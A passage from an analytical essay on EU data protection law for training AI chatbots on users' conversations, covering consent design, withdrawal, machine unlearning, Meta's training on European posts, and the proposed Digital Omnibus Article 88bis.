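Developers differ in how they describe what they use personal data for. Google says it uses chats to provide, maintain, improve and develop its products, services and machine-learning technologies. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions accuracy, general capabilities, safety and solving the user's own problems. In 2025 Anthropic named coding, analysis, reasoning and the detection of harmful content as areas that would improve. Anthropic's list is the most informative, but it describes benefits and sets no limits on what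 the resulting models may do.

CNIL does not accept "development and improvement of an AI system" or "development of a generative AI model" as a purpose, because neither defines what the model might be able to do. For a general-purpose system, CNIL asks the developer in *AI system development* to name the type of model, such as a large language model, and its technically feasible capabilities. As good practice, the developer can also state which capabilities carry the most risk and which functions it has excluded. CNIL applies the rule on purposes flexibly to general-purpose systems, according to Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*.

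Consent to training is hard to make specific because a developer cannot know everything a general model will do before training it, and other companies will then build their own products on it. A chat about alcohol and a new medicine might help train a model that later answers patients' questions, assesses insurance claims and writes drug advertisements. The person who wrote the chat might welcome the first use and object to the other two. A notice listing every foreseeable use would be too long to read and would still be incomplete.

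A developer could more easily say what it will not do. "We will train general language models on your chats, but we will not use them to imitate your voice or build an advertising profile of you" leaves many uses open but sets a limit that people can understand and a regulator can check. Training another language model of the same kind would probably fall within the stated purpose, while a developer that wanted to clone voices would have to ask for consent again.

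### An experiment on whether people understand

A clear notice does not help people who skip it. In the ultimatum-game experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool, most participants chose not to read about the training. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better screen could improve understanding. The study asked 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Each parent saw the same privacy policy in one of six randomly assigned designs and had to scroll to the end.

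The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions without being able to look back, and needed five correct answers to pass. In three of the designs, parents who failed the quiz reviewed the material and tried again, and only those who eventually passed could consent. In the other three, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever their score.

| Design | Passed first time | Passed by second attempt | Median time on policy, first attempt | Found the process a burden |
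|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | No second attempt | 10 seconds | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | No second attempt | 8 seconds | 19% |
| Highlighted, on six timed pages | 31% | No second attempt | 55 seconds | 24% |
| Highlighted, with simple explanations | 21% | 35% | 39 seconds | 41% |
| Highlighted, with explanations, on six timed pages | 15% | 44% | 51 seconds | 44% |
| Plain text, then seven timed slides | 42% | 54% | 70 seconds | 31% |

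The slides, which showed the key terms a second time in simple language with pictures, had the best results, though the repetition may have helped more than the format. Highlighting alone made almost no difference. Splitting the highlighted policy into pages that stayed on screen for at least five seconds seemed to help, but not when the pages also included explanations. With only about 50 parents per design, some of these differences are probably due to chance. After Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the slides reliably beat only the timed pages with explanations, and no design reliably beat plain text.

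The slides added only a modest amount of time, because parents who saw them answered the quiz faster. Their median total was 152 seconds, compared with 122 for plain text. A second attempt added about one to two and a half minutes, depending on the design. Two thirds of the parents who retook the quiz improved their score, but they answered the same questions again and knew which ones they had got wrong.

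Among parents who could consent regardless of their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed and 96.9% of those who passed consented. Parents also overestimated their understanding. About 85% said afterwards that they understood the terms, although only a third had passed the quiz by the end.

These results do not show that understanding has no effect on people's choices, because the decision was hypothetical and the researchers had recruited the parents to give feedback on the app. The protections in the policy were also fairly ordinary, so parents who understood it may have seen little reason to refuse. A chatbot user who learns that a stranger may read their medical questions has a stronger reason to refuse.

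The experiment did not cover AI training. People might understand a screen about training better, since it would have far less to explain than a whole privacy policy. But the parents did worst on a question about binding arbitration, which only 32% answered correctly, and best on how to delete their child's data, at 78%. Memorisation by a model may be closer to arbitration, since it is an unfamiliar idea with consequences that are hard to picture. Of the 1,207 people who started the study, 914 did not finish, and most of those left near the beginning. Those who stayed may have been more patient than ordinary users.

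The EDPB suggests that companies test their consent screens. In its example, a company shows a draft to a representative panel of customers, asks what they understood, and revises the text until the panel finds it clear. The GDPR does not require proof that each person understood, so a chatbot developer could use this method without quizzing every user. However, the EDPB sets no pass mark, and in the KidsZone study, even with the best design, nearly half of the parents did not meet the study's standard after two attempts.

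### Withdrawing consent

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The company must tell them about this right before they agree. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

According to the EDPB, someone who consented in an app must be able to withdraw in the same app, free of charge and without getting a worse service. The Board's example of a breach is a festival that collects consent with one click on its ticket page but makes people phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. Once someone withdraws, the company must stop the use they had consented to and delete the data unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. It cannot continue that use under legitimate interest without telling them.

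Users need not withdraw consent by the same action they used to give it. But if a developer obtained consent with one click in a pop-up and put the off switch where ChatGPT has its own, behind the account menu, "Settings" and "Data controls", withdrawing would take several clicks and some searching. A permanent link beside the chat box would be much safer legally.

### From a stored chat to a later model

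Suppose the woman who asked about alcohol and her new medicine consented to training. While her conversation is only a stored chat, withdrawal works well because the developer can leave it out of training. She can also delete the chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives 30 days for removing a deleted chat from its storage systems. Withdrawing consent does not delete the chat, because the company also stores it to provide the service.

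Withdrawal is harder to apply to copies without her name. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account and says this is why it does not delete them along with the user's other activity. Google does not rely on consent for typed chats, but a developer that did might want to do the same. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* says a company need not keep identifying details just so people can withdraw, provided it told them this beforehand and they agreed on that basis.

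After copying a chat into a training set, the developer can still remove it before the next training run. To keep its promise to leave a user's older chats out of future training, Anthropic presumably needs some way to recognise them, because it may store training data in de-identified form. OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations after someone opts out. If OpenAI relied on consent, that promise would be too narrow, because withdrawing consent must also stop further use of old conversations.

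A training run may already be under way when a user withdraws consent, and Anthropic leaves the data in such runs. Article 7(3) of the GDPR protects what the developer did before the withdrawal, but not the rest of the run. The developer could skip any of the user's passages that had not yet been used in training, although it could not easily reverse the changes already made to the model. A strict reading of the law would require the developer at least to skip those passages.

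The finished model contains no separate file with her chat that the developer could delete. If the model can reproduce the chat, the developer is arguably still storing her data. Otherwise, it is much less clear what use of her data the developer should stop. The training itself remains lawful if her consent was valid. Article 7(3) protects only earlier use that was lawful, so a model trained without a valid legal basis raises a different question.

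Leaving the woman's chat out of the next training set removes its influence only if the developer trains the next model from scratch. Developers also build on models they already have, and OpenAI says ChatGPT improves through "further training" on conversations. Adjustments from the chat could then carry over into a new model even if the chat was no longer in the training set.

### What machine unlearning can do

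*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, ideally without training the whole model again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result closely matches a model that never saw the data. If D is the full training set and F is the part to forget, the condition is

distance(unlearned model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ

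Training is partly random, so the distance compares the range of models each procedure could produce, not two individual models. τ is the largest distance allowed. Exact unlearning requires τ to be zero, which Yoon and colleagues say is rarely attainable for large models. Retraining without the data would achieve it, but *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) describes retraining large models from scratch as often computationally infeasible.

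Many methods called unlearning only lower the chance that the model will produce certain text, or train it to refuse certain questions. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which the supposedly unlearned information came back after someone rephrased the question, asked in another language or gave the model a little more training.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to late August 2026, also found that such recovery tests can show that unlearning failed when it had seemed to work. The review adds that information may survive outside the model, such as in a chatbot's memory or a search index, and that comparing a model before and after unlearning can expose what the developer removed. Defining what to remove is also hard. The woman wants her conversation removed, but other users still need the model to answer questions about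 the medicine, and perhaps about her village.

Developers can use a technique called differential privacy to limit in advance how much any one record affects a model. Xu and colleagues note that this does not fulfill a later request for removal.

CNIL's advice takes these limits into account. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, they should filter the model's output. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A filter may keep the woman's conversation from reaching other users, but it does not change the model.

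### A change of mind after release

Suppose the woman consented through a fairly designed screen, knowing that reviewers might read her chat, that the model might memorise it and that the developer might be unable to remove it. The developer released the model three months later. A year after that, she is standing for her village council and regrets sharing the chat.

If a user validly consented to training on her chat, withdrawing that consent later does not make the earlier training unlawful. The developer must delete the training copy and keep the chat out of later training runs, but the released model continues to work as before.

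The developer could reply that she knew this would happen. That is a good response to a complaint that it misled her, but a poor one to her withdrawal. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, even if they were warned. CNIL gives such warnings some weight when it decides which identifying details a company must keep, but this does not mean that a company may keep repeating someone's words after she has withdrawn.

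The right response for the developer seems to depend on whether anyone can extract the conversation from the model. If careful attempts fail, the conversation has probably left only a tiny effect on the model's huge number of parameters, mixed with the effects of everyone else's data. Leaving that effect in place does her little harm, and under Article 7(3) earlier lawful use can have lasting results. If the model does repeat the conversation, the developer should at least block that output immediately and remove the conversation's influence at the next retraining. Some cases will fall in between, because a better attempt at extraction might succeed where earlier ones failed.

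Blocking is possible only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish their models for download, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters. According to PPC Land, CNIL expects developers to supply updated versions and allows them to require by contract that users run only those, but such a contract will not bind everyone who has a copy. Once a model is released for anyone to download, her consent is practically irreversible, even if she can still turn off the switch with one click.

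## Training without asking: legitimate interest and the right to object

A developer can claim a legitimate interest in personal data, start training, and leave it to people to object. Because it doesn't rely on consent, it doesn't have to deal with people withdrawing it. The GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interest, so a developer may rely on legitimate interest if it passes a three-step test.

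The Board published the final version of its general advice on the test in November 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) warn companies against treating legitimate interest as a last resort and against choosing it because it looks less demanding than consent. A company must carry out and document the test before it uses any data.

### The three-step test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the test to AI models.

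**Interest.** The company's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. The Board accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so most developers should pass this step easily.

To pass the **necessity** test, a company must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose just as effectively. A developer fails this test if it could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data. It must also justify the amount of data it uses.

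The Board adds that the less intrusive options may depend on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people concerned. It cites an October 2024 CJEU judgment about the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' details to sponsors. The court noted that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. That case was about giving data to other companies, so it does not automatically apply to a developer training its own model, but a chatbot developer can ask its users at least as easily as a tennis association can ask its members.

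The developer can argue that asking is less effective because some people will refuse and many will not answer. That argument may be too broad, because if every lost user counts as lost effectiveness, asking can never be an equally effective alternative, and the tennis judgment would have little point. The developer would be more persuasive if it showed that the model gets noticeably worse without data from the people who refuse.

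**Balance.** People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. These include privacy, freedom of expression and control over their data. Freedom of expression is included because people who expect companies to collect whatever they write may censor themselves. The result depends on how sensitive the data are, how likely they are to leak, and whether people could reasonably expect the use. If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards, but the Board doesn't count measures that the GDPR already requires.

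Training on a public blog post about football would probably pass the legitimate interest test. Training on the woman's question about alcohol and her new medicine is much harder to justify, because she asked it in private and it concerns her health. Article 9 also applies to health data, and legitimate interest is not among its exceptions. A developer that trains on chats without explicit consent therefore has to filter out health data or find another exception.

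### What the right to object guarantees

The right to object under Article 21 is weaker than an unconditional opt-out. A person may object for reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Only when the data is used for direct marketing can people object without giving a reason, and the company must always stop.

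Someone who simply dislikes AI might therefore have no valid objection to training under Article 21, while a woman hiding from a violent former partner clearly would. The switches in ChatGPT and Claude go further than Article 21, because users don't have to give a reason and the company does not weigh their choice. A developer that relies on legitimate interest can present such a switch as an extra safeguard. In its July 2026 draft guidelines on scraping, discussed below, the Board lists a right to object in advance, which people can use at their own discretion, among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing step.

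The timing of an objection matters as much as its grounds. Because withdrawing data from a finished model is so hard, the right to object is worth much less if people can use it only after training has begun.

### When the training was unlawful

If a developer fails the test, it has trained its model without a legal basis. Under Opinion 28/2024, the consequences for the model's later use depend largely on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about a person from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. It does not assume that models trained on personal data meet this standard.

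| Situation after unlawful training | Effect on later use, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful |
| The model still contains personal data and another company uses it | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it |
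| The developer has made the model anonymous | The earlier breach should not affect the model's operation, because the GDPR does not apply to it |

Regulators can fine the developer in any of these situations. They can also order it to erase the unlawfully used data, or to erase the model itself if the order is proportionate and nothing milder would work.

The Board's position in the last row of the table limits what any consent requirement could achieve. A developer could ignore people's refusals, train on their chats, and risk a fine, but still keep the model if it then showed that nobody could extract the chats. One could defend this position by arguing that an anonymous model no longer exposes anyone. But anonymity would not help someone who refused because they did not want to help build the model at all, rather than because they feared a leak.

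### Meta's training on European posts

Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts is the best-known test of legitimate interest for AI training. In May 2024 the company told European users that, from 26 June, it would train on their public posts and photographs. To object, users had to fill in a form explaining how the training affected them.

On 6 June noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries, arguing that Meta needed opt-in consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator because its European headquarters is in Dublin, asked the company to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. In September the Irish regulator asked the Board when a developer may rely on legitimate interest, since national authorities had no common position. The Board answered with Opinion 28/2024, which sets out general criteria and does not rule on Meta.

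In April 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends. It notified users in the app and by email, with a link to a new objection form. Users no longer had to give a reason for objecting, and Meta promised to honour every objection, including those it had received in 2024.

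The Irish regulator let Meta's plan go ahead. In a statement on 21 May 2025, it listed changes that Meta had made on its recommendation, including clearer notices, an easier form, a longer notice period, removal of identifying details and filters on the model's output. It also required Meta to report by October on how well these measures worked.

This was not a ruling that the training was lawful. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI companies as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, through which it tries to influence products before launch. This method can produce changes quickly, as it did here, but complainants get no decision on their legal argument.

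A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training needed large amounts of data which nobody could reliably anonymise, and that no milder method would work equally well. When balancing the interests, the judges gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company was using only posts that search engines could also find, had removed names and email addresses, and had given users time to object or make their posts private.

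The judges reached this view in urgent proceedings, after only a preliminary examination. Some of the safeguards they relied on help account holders more than other people. For example, a man whose cousin named him in a public post in 2012 cannot change her settings and may not know the post exists.

The court also rejected an argument under the Digital Markets Act because it did not think Meta was combining an individual's data from different services. The October 2025 draft guidelines on gatekeepers, which require consent for combining data in this way, suggest that the point is still unsettled.

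Meanwhile, on 14 May, noyb had sent Meta a formal demand to stop and threatened to sue on behalf of consumers across the EU. It argued that competitors without a social network had trained good models, so Meta was unlikely to need everyone's posts. The Hamburg data protection authority opened its own urgent proceedings but soon dropped them in favour of a joint European approach. Training began on 27 May 2025.

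Meta has since continued to train on public posts, and the legal question remains contested. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (October 2026), an article from a German website about AI, reports that developers often rely on legitimate interest but that its validity for training has been disputed.

### The design of an opt-out

A company that relies on legitimate interest still decides whether to show users a screen and how to design it. Meta sent its notice as a notification and an email, among the many others it sends. To refuse, users had to notice it, open the link and submit the form before training began. Users who objected later could only keep their posts out of future training.

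Each step loses some people. The share who refuse is roughly

share who notice × share of those who object × share of those who finish

Suppose 40% of users notice a company's message about AI training, two thirds of those are opposed, and half of the opponents complete the objection form. About 13% of users refuse, and the company trains on the data of the other 87%. Now suppose the company sends the same message to the same people, whose opinions haven't changed, but may use only the data of those who complete a form to agree. If 40% again notice, one third of those are willing, and half of the willing complete the form, about 7% agree. These figures are invented, although the 40% and two-thirds figures are close to what noyb's survey of German users found about recall and opposition.

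Under an opt-out, the company also benefits if the choice is hard to find. In the same calculation, halving the share of people who notice it would raise the share of users whose data the company can train on from 87% to about 93%. Under opt-in, it would cut that share from 7% to about 3%, so the company would want everyone to see the question.

The law only loosely limits this incentive. Article 21 requires a company to tell people explicitly about the right to object, and to present it clearly and separately from other information. The GDPR also requires companies to make it easier for people to use their rights. The Board's objections to hidden options and needless steps apply here too, although the *Planet49* ban on pre-selection does not.

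A developer relying on legitimate interest does not need permission to train on personal data, and a person who does nothing leaves its right to do so in place. As with consent, silence does not count as a yes. If the developer passes the three-step test, it can lawfully use the data of people who never saw the notice, but it cannot truthfully report that they chose to contribute.

### People a developer cannot ask

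The best argument for legitimate interest concerns people who have no account, because nobody can show a consent screen to everyone who appears on a billion web pages. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft released for public comment in July, says that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping, since the developer usually cannot identify everyone concerned.

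The Board does not treat publishing a page, or appearing on one, as consent to training, even if the website's robots.txt file lets crawlers in. But what the website does can affect what people reasonably expect. Users can expect AI developers to collect their posts if a platform is open to everyone and tells them that others may scrape it, but not if it blocks crawlers and promises not to allow AI training.

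Two further EDPB examples show roughly when a company can rely on legitimate interest. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra protection against misuse, cannot. A company building a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible content that people have clearly made public themselves, leaves out copyrighted material whose owners have objected, limits memorisation and lists its sources. This second company is unusually careful, and the example does not cover what people have written about somebody else, which makes up much of the web.

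Objecting is also difficult for people whose data has been scraped. They would have to know which companies had collected it, and those companies may not be able to tell which passages are about the person objecting. The Board suggests opt-out lists that people can join before collection starts. To join one, they have to give the developer more personal data by identifying which accounts or pages are theirs. They would also need to repeat this for every developer, unless developers shared a list.

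Sensitive data are another problem, because a crawler will inevitably pick up some information about people's health or politics. The Board thinks a CJEU judgment on search engines may help. The court let search engines handle such data within the limits of their responsibilities and capabilities, which in practice meant removing links when people asked. The Board would allow something similar for small amounts of sensitive data collected by accident, provided the developer takes measures to keep such data out and to stop the model from revealing them.

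Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, objects that the comparison leaves out what justified the court's flexibility. A search engine can remove one person's link, but a developer can only filter what its model produces. This serious objection could lead to a stricter rule that bars developers from scraping pages likely to contain sensitive data, or to a looser one that accepts filtering as the best available remedy.

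Consent does not work for scraped pages because the developer cannot ask the people whose data appears on them. That alone does not justify the training, which must still pass the three-step test. Some people online can be asked, however. In another of the Board's examples, a developer collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses. The Board says the developer must inform each of them individually. It could do so by email and ask for their consent in the same message.

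The argument is weaker still for account holders. A developer can ask a chatbot user before using her conversation, as Anthropic did in 2025. Her consent would not cover a friend whose illness she describes, so the developer would still need legitimate interest and good filters for the friend's data. A single chat may therefore need two legal bases, and it is not obvious that the friend's case, which is harder, should decide how the developer treats the user.

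### Whether consent would leave too little data

Developers also fear that a consent rule would leave them with too little data, or with data from an unrepresentative group. Meta argued in 2025 that its models needed European posts to learn the continent's dialects, local knowledge and humour. If few people in a small language community consented to training, the model might work badly for that community.

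For example, a hypothetical platform might have 100 million adult users, 20 million of them over 60. Under opt-in, 10% of younger users agree to AI training on their data, but only 2% of older users do. Under opt-out, 5% of younger users and 10% of older users refuse.

| | Younger users in training | Older users in training | Older users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 80 million | 20 million | 20% |
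| Opt-in | 8 million | 0.4 million | 5% |
| Opt-out | 76 million | 18 million | 19% |

The opt-out group resembles the whole population much more closely, but the developer could correct the opt-in group by using the data of all 400,000 older users and only 1.6 million of the younger ones. That restores older users' 20% share and still leaves two million people. A start-up with 100,000 users and the same opt-in rates would be left with only 2,000, so a consent rule would hurt small developers more than Meta.

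Even after the developer corrects for age, people who agree may write about less private subjects than people who refuse, and a model trained on their chats might be worse at answering medical or legal questions. The developer could not easily detect this, because it would not have the missing conversations to compare. It could instead pay volunteers to hold conversations on these subjects.

The low opt-in rates in this argument also depend on the design. Very few people turn on a switch they have to look for, but in several cookie experiments a majority agreed when they saw two equal buttons. Anthropic released several generations of Claude while training on consumer chats only from people who had opted in, which shows that a company can build a leading chatbot without using everyone's conversations by default. More chats might still improve a model, and Anthropic has since changed its policy.

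### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. Companies would have to put safeguards in place and give people an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than the right in Article 21.

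According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the proposed addition in their joint opinion of February 2026. This fits the Board's existing position that developers can already use legitimate interest if they pass the test. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, warned that a special rule could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

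National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also doubtful. In written comments in the spring, Latvia objected that the GDPR should remain technology-neutral. A compromise text dated 15 April then dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final, and Article 88c was still missing in June. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) regretted its removal and complained that much of the reform had moved into explanatory recitals and Board guidance, which do not bind companies and courts as an article does.

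Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought back a similar provision under a new number, Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from the European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it because it would let companies train AI on the data of students and educators. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), noyb's founder Max Schrems warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

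Governments were still divided in early October. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the clause as a breach of technological neutrality. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data and to anonymise that data. Some countries had pressed for a reference to the right to object, and the presidency added one.

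The Council's negotiating position, adopted on 21 October 2026, includes Article 88bis. According to KIberblick, the article lets companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, when they develop or operate AI. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to such processing whatever its legal basis. Health data and other sensitive data may be present only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

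| | GDPR today | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, case by case | Named in the law | Named in the law |
| Weighing of interests | Required | Required | Still required, according to KIberblick |
| Right to object | Depends on the person's situation; the company may show overriding reasons | Unconditional | The existing right under Article 21 |

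The Council also proposes that pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names, should not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that bought such a dataset might then fall outside the GDPR for that data and need neither consent nor legitimate interest.

### How the two sides read the new article

noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation". On its reading, the law would assume that an AI company's interest outweighs people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for chats they wrote decades ago. It considers the safeguards empty, because the Council only refers to duties that companies already have. It also expects the largest American platforms to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

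Supporters see the Commission's proposals as a clarification. *Digital Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, finds that they make the law more certain where the present rules are hard to apply, without fundamentally changing policy. Irish ministers made a broader economic case for the whole package. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes one as saying it will reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation".

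The disagreement is about how much of the three-step test the new article would settle. If it only confirms that AI development is a legitimate interest, it settles just the first step, which developers already pass. They would still have to show that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh the developers' interest. If courts take the article as a sign that lawmakers have already weighed those rights against that interest, noyb is right about its effect. KIberblick's account favours the narrower reading, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires the interests to be weighed. But a court like the one in Cologne, deciding a close case quickly, would probably treat the new article as a further reason to side with the developer.

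noyb is largely right about the right to object. Anyone can already object under Article 21 when a company relies on legitimate interest, so for most training the Council's reference adds nothing. It would matter only if a company used some other legal basis. The Council's version is also weaker than the Commission's, since an unconditional right would have spared people from explaining their situation.

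Some of the people who would have to apply the rule also oppose it. Kitson (2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and covers one industry, but the respondents work for companies the change is meant to help.

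Reports conflict on how Germany voted. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the text with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific, and KIberblick repeats it. The German objections the two describe concern cookie notices, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Germany also pushed for looser data protection rules throughout the negotiations. It may well have favoured the AI clause and voted against the package for other reasons, which would explain noyb's description.

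The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. In October, its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments. They disagree on the central issue. According to Ströbele Romero, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand says there can be no compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Parliament could still delete the article, restore the unconditional right to object, or require consent from account holders and keep legitimate interest as the basis for using the data of people whom developers cannot ask.

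## Does the influence of design defeat consent?

Requiring consent for AI training would achieve little if a company could get almost any answer it wanted by redesigning the screen. A sceptic could set out the worry as an argument:

1. Screens that give people the same information produce very different consent rates.
2. So many people's answers depend on the design and not on a settled wish.
3. The company that wants consent chooses the design.
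4. Consent that depends on the other party's design choices does not authorise the use of someone's data.
5. So a consent requirement cannot govern AI training.

The cookie experiments support premise 1, at least for cookies. An invented example helps with the other premises. Suppose a chatbot developer tests two lawful screens. Both give the same short explanation of training, show two equally prominent buttons, neither preselected, and require an answer before the user can continue. On the *explicit screen*, the buttons read "Train on my chats" and "Don't train on my chats", and 20% of users agree. On the *Accept screen*, they read "Accept" and "Decline", and 50% agree. The gap is realistic, because changing the button labels in the French cookie experiment also moved answers by 30 percentage points.

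### Whose answers depend on the screen

The simplest reading is that 20% of users would agree on either screen, 30% would agree only on the Accept screen, and 50% would refuse on both. The developer can't observe this directly, because each person saw only one screen. A few people might do the opposite and agree only when the button mentions training, perhaps because a bare "Accept" makes them suspicious. If c is their share of all users, in percent, then

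agree on both screens = 20 − c

agree only on the Accept screen = 30 + c

refuse on both screens = 50 − c

The share of people whose answer depends on the screen is (30 + 2c)%, which is at least 30% and could in theory reach 70%. Setting c to zero keeps the example simple and is the assumption least favourable to the sceptic.

Even then, 30 of every 50 people who agree on the Accept screen would have refused on the explicit one. The same doubt applies to refusals, because 80% of users refuse on the explicit screen, and 30 of every 80 who do would have agreed if the buttons had said "Accept" and "Decline".

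Premise 2 is right that many answers depend on the design, but such an answer need not go against what the person wants. Some of the 30% may not care about training, like the 27% of German users who told noyb's pollsters they didn't, and they lose nothing they value by clicking "Accept". Others may have skipped the explanation and would object if they knew what they had allowed. Their problem is ignorance. Both screens display the same information, but these users may learn from the explicit one something they missed on the other. A third group has read everything and has mixed feelings, and the label is enough to change their answer.

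The half who refuse on both screens might agree on one that made refusing harder. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who want to decline cookies will make an extra effort to do so. Some clearly do, but in later experiments, moving "reject all" to a second page cut refusals by about half or more.

### When influence invalidates consent

Premise 4 is about what consent does. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, describe consent as a way for competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted in Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), calls this "moral magic" because consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift.

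For consent to be valid, the person must be capable of making the decision and must agree voluntarily. Millum and Bromwich add that she must also understand what she is authorising. None of these conditions requires her to give the same answer on every possible screen. An adult who reads the explanation, loses nothing by refusing and clicks "Accept" appears to meet all three, even if she would have refused on a different screen. The design could therefore invalidate her consent only by interfering with her understanding or her freedom to choose.

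Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, patients' consent gradually replaced trust in the doctor's judgement during the twentieth century. A doctor can describe the same risk as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, but patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear about survival, which is known as a *framing effect*.

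The philosopher Jason Hanna reaches a conclusion close to premise 4. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (Director, 2024) explains that Hanna thinks a patient who would agree to an operation under one description but refuse it under the other has, paradoxically, both given up her right and kept it. Her actual answer therefore cannot settle whether the doctor may operate. On this view, the 30% have not authorised anything.

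Director replies that people often consent for trivial reasons. If a customer orders the salad special because the waiter mentioned it, he should bring it, even if she would have ordered steak had he mentioned that instead. Discounting every choice of this kind would mean overriding competent adults merely for being inconsistent. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, likewise argues that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself make consent invalid. This seems right, so premise 4 is too strong as it stands. A rise in the consent rate from 20% to 50% does not show that any particular person's consent is invalid.

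Director's defence fits a chatbot developer less well than a doctor, however, because it assumes that the doctor acts in good faith and frames the choice towards what the patient wants. On one account of autonomy, a choice is autonomous if it fits the person's own desires. Director accepts that, on this account, framing that steers a patient away from what she wants would undermine her consent. The Accept screen would then undermine the consent of a user who would rather keep her chats out of training, but not that of an indifferent user. On a rival account, a choice is autonomous unless coercion or similar interference affected how the person reached it. Director thinks framing is too weak an influence to count as such interference, so on this account both users have validly consented.

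Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, takes a position between Hanna's and Director's, arguing that framing matters where ignorance would. Someone can validly agree to buy a bicycle even if the seller never mentions the risk of injury, or says that 90% of riders are satisfied rather than that 10% are not. Surgery is different because more is at stake and a patient cannot easily learn what the doctor knows. Doctors must therefore inform their patients, and Chwang argues that for the same reasons they must try to remove framing effects.

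AI training resembles surgery in one of these respects, because the developer knows who reads the chats and how much its models memorise, and users have no easy way to find out. The stakes are low for a request for a soup recipe and high for a conversation about HIV, but the developer asks only once for permission to use both. The GDPR requires consent to be informed even when the data is trivial. If Chwang is right to treat ignorance and framing alike, that requirement gives some reason to distrust the answers of the 30% as well.

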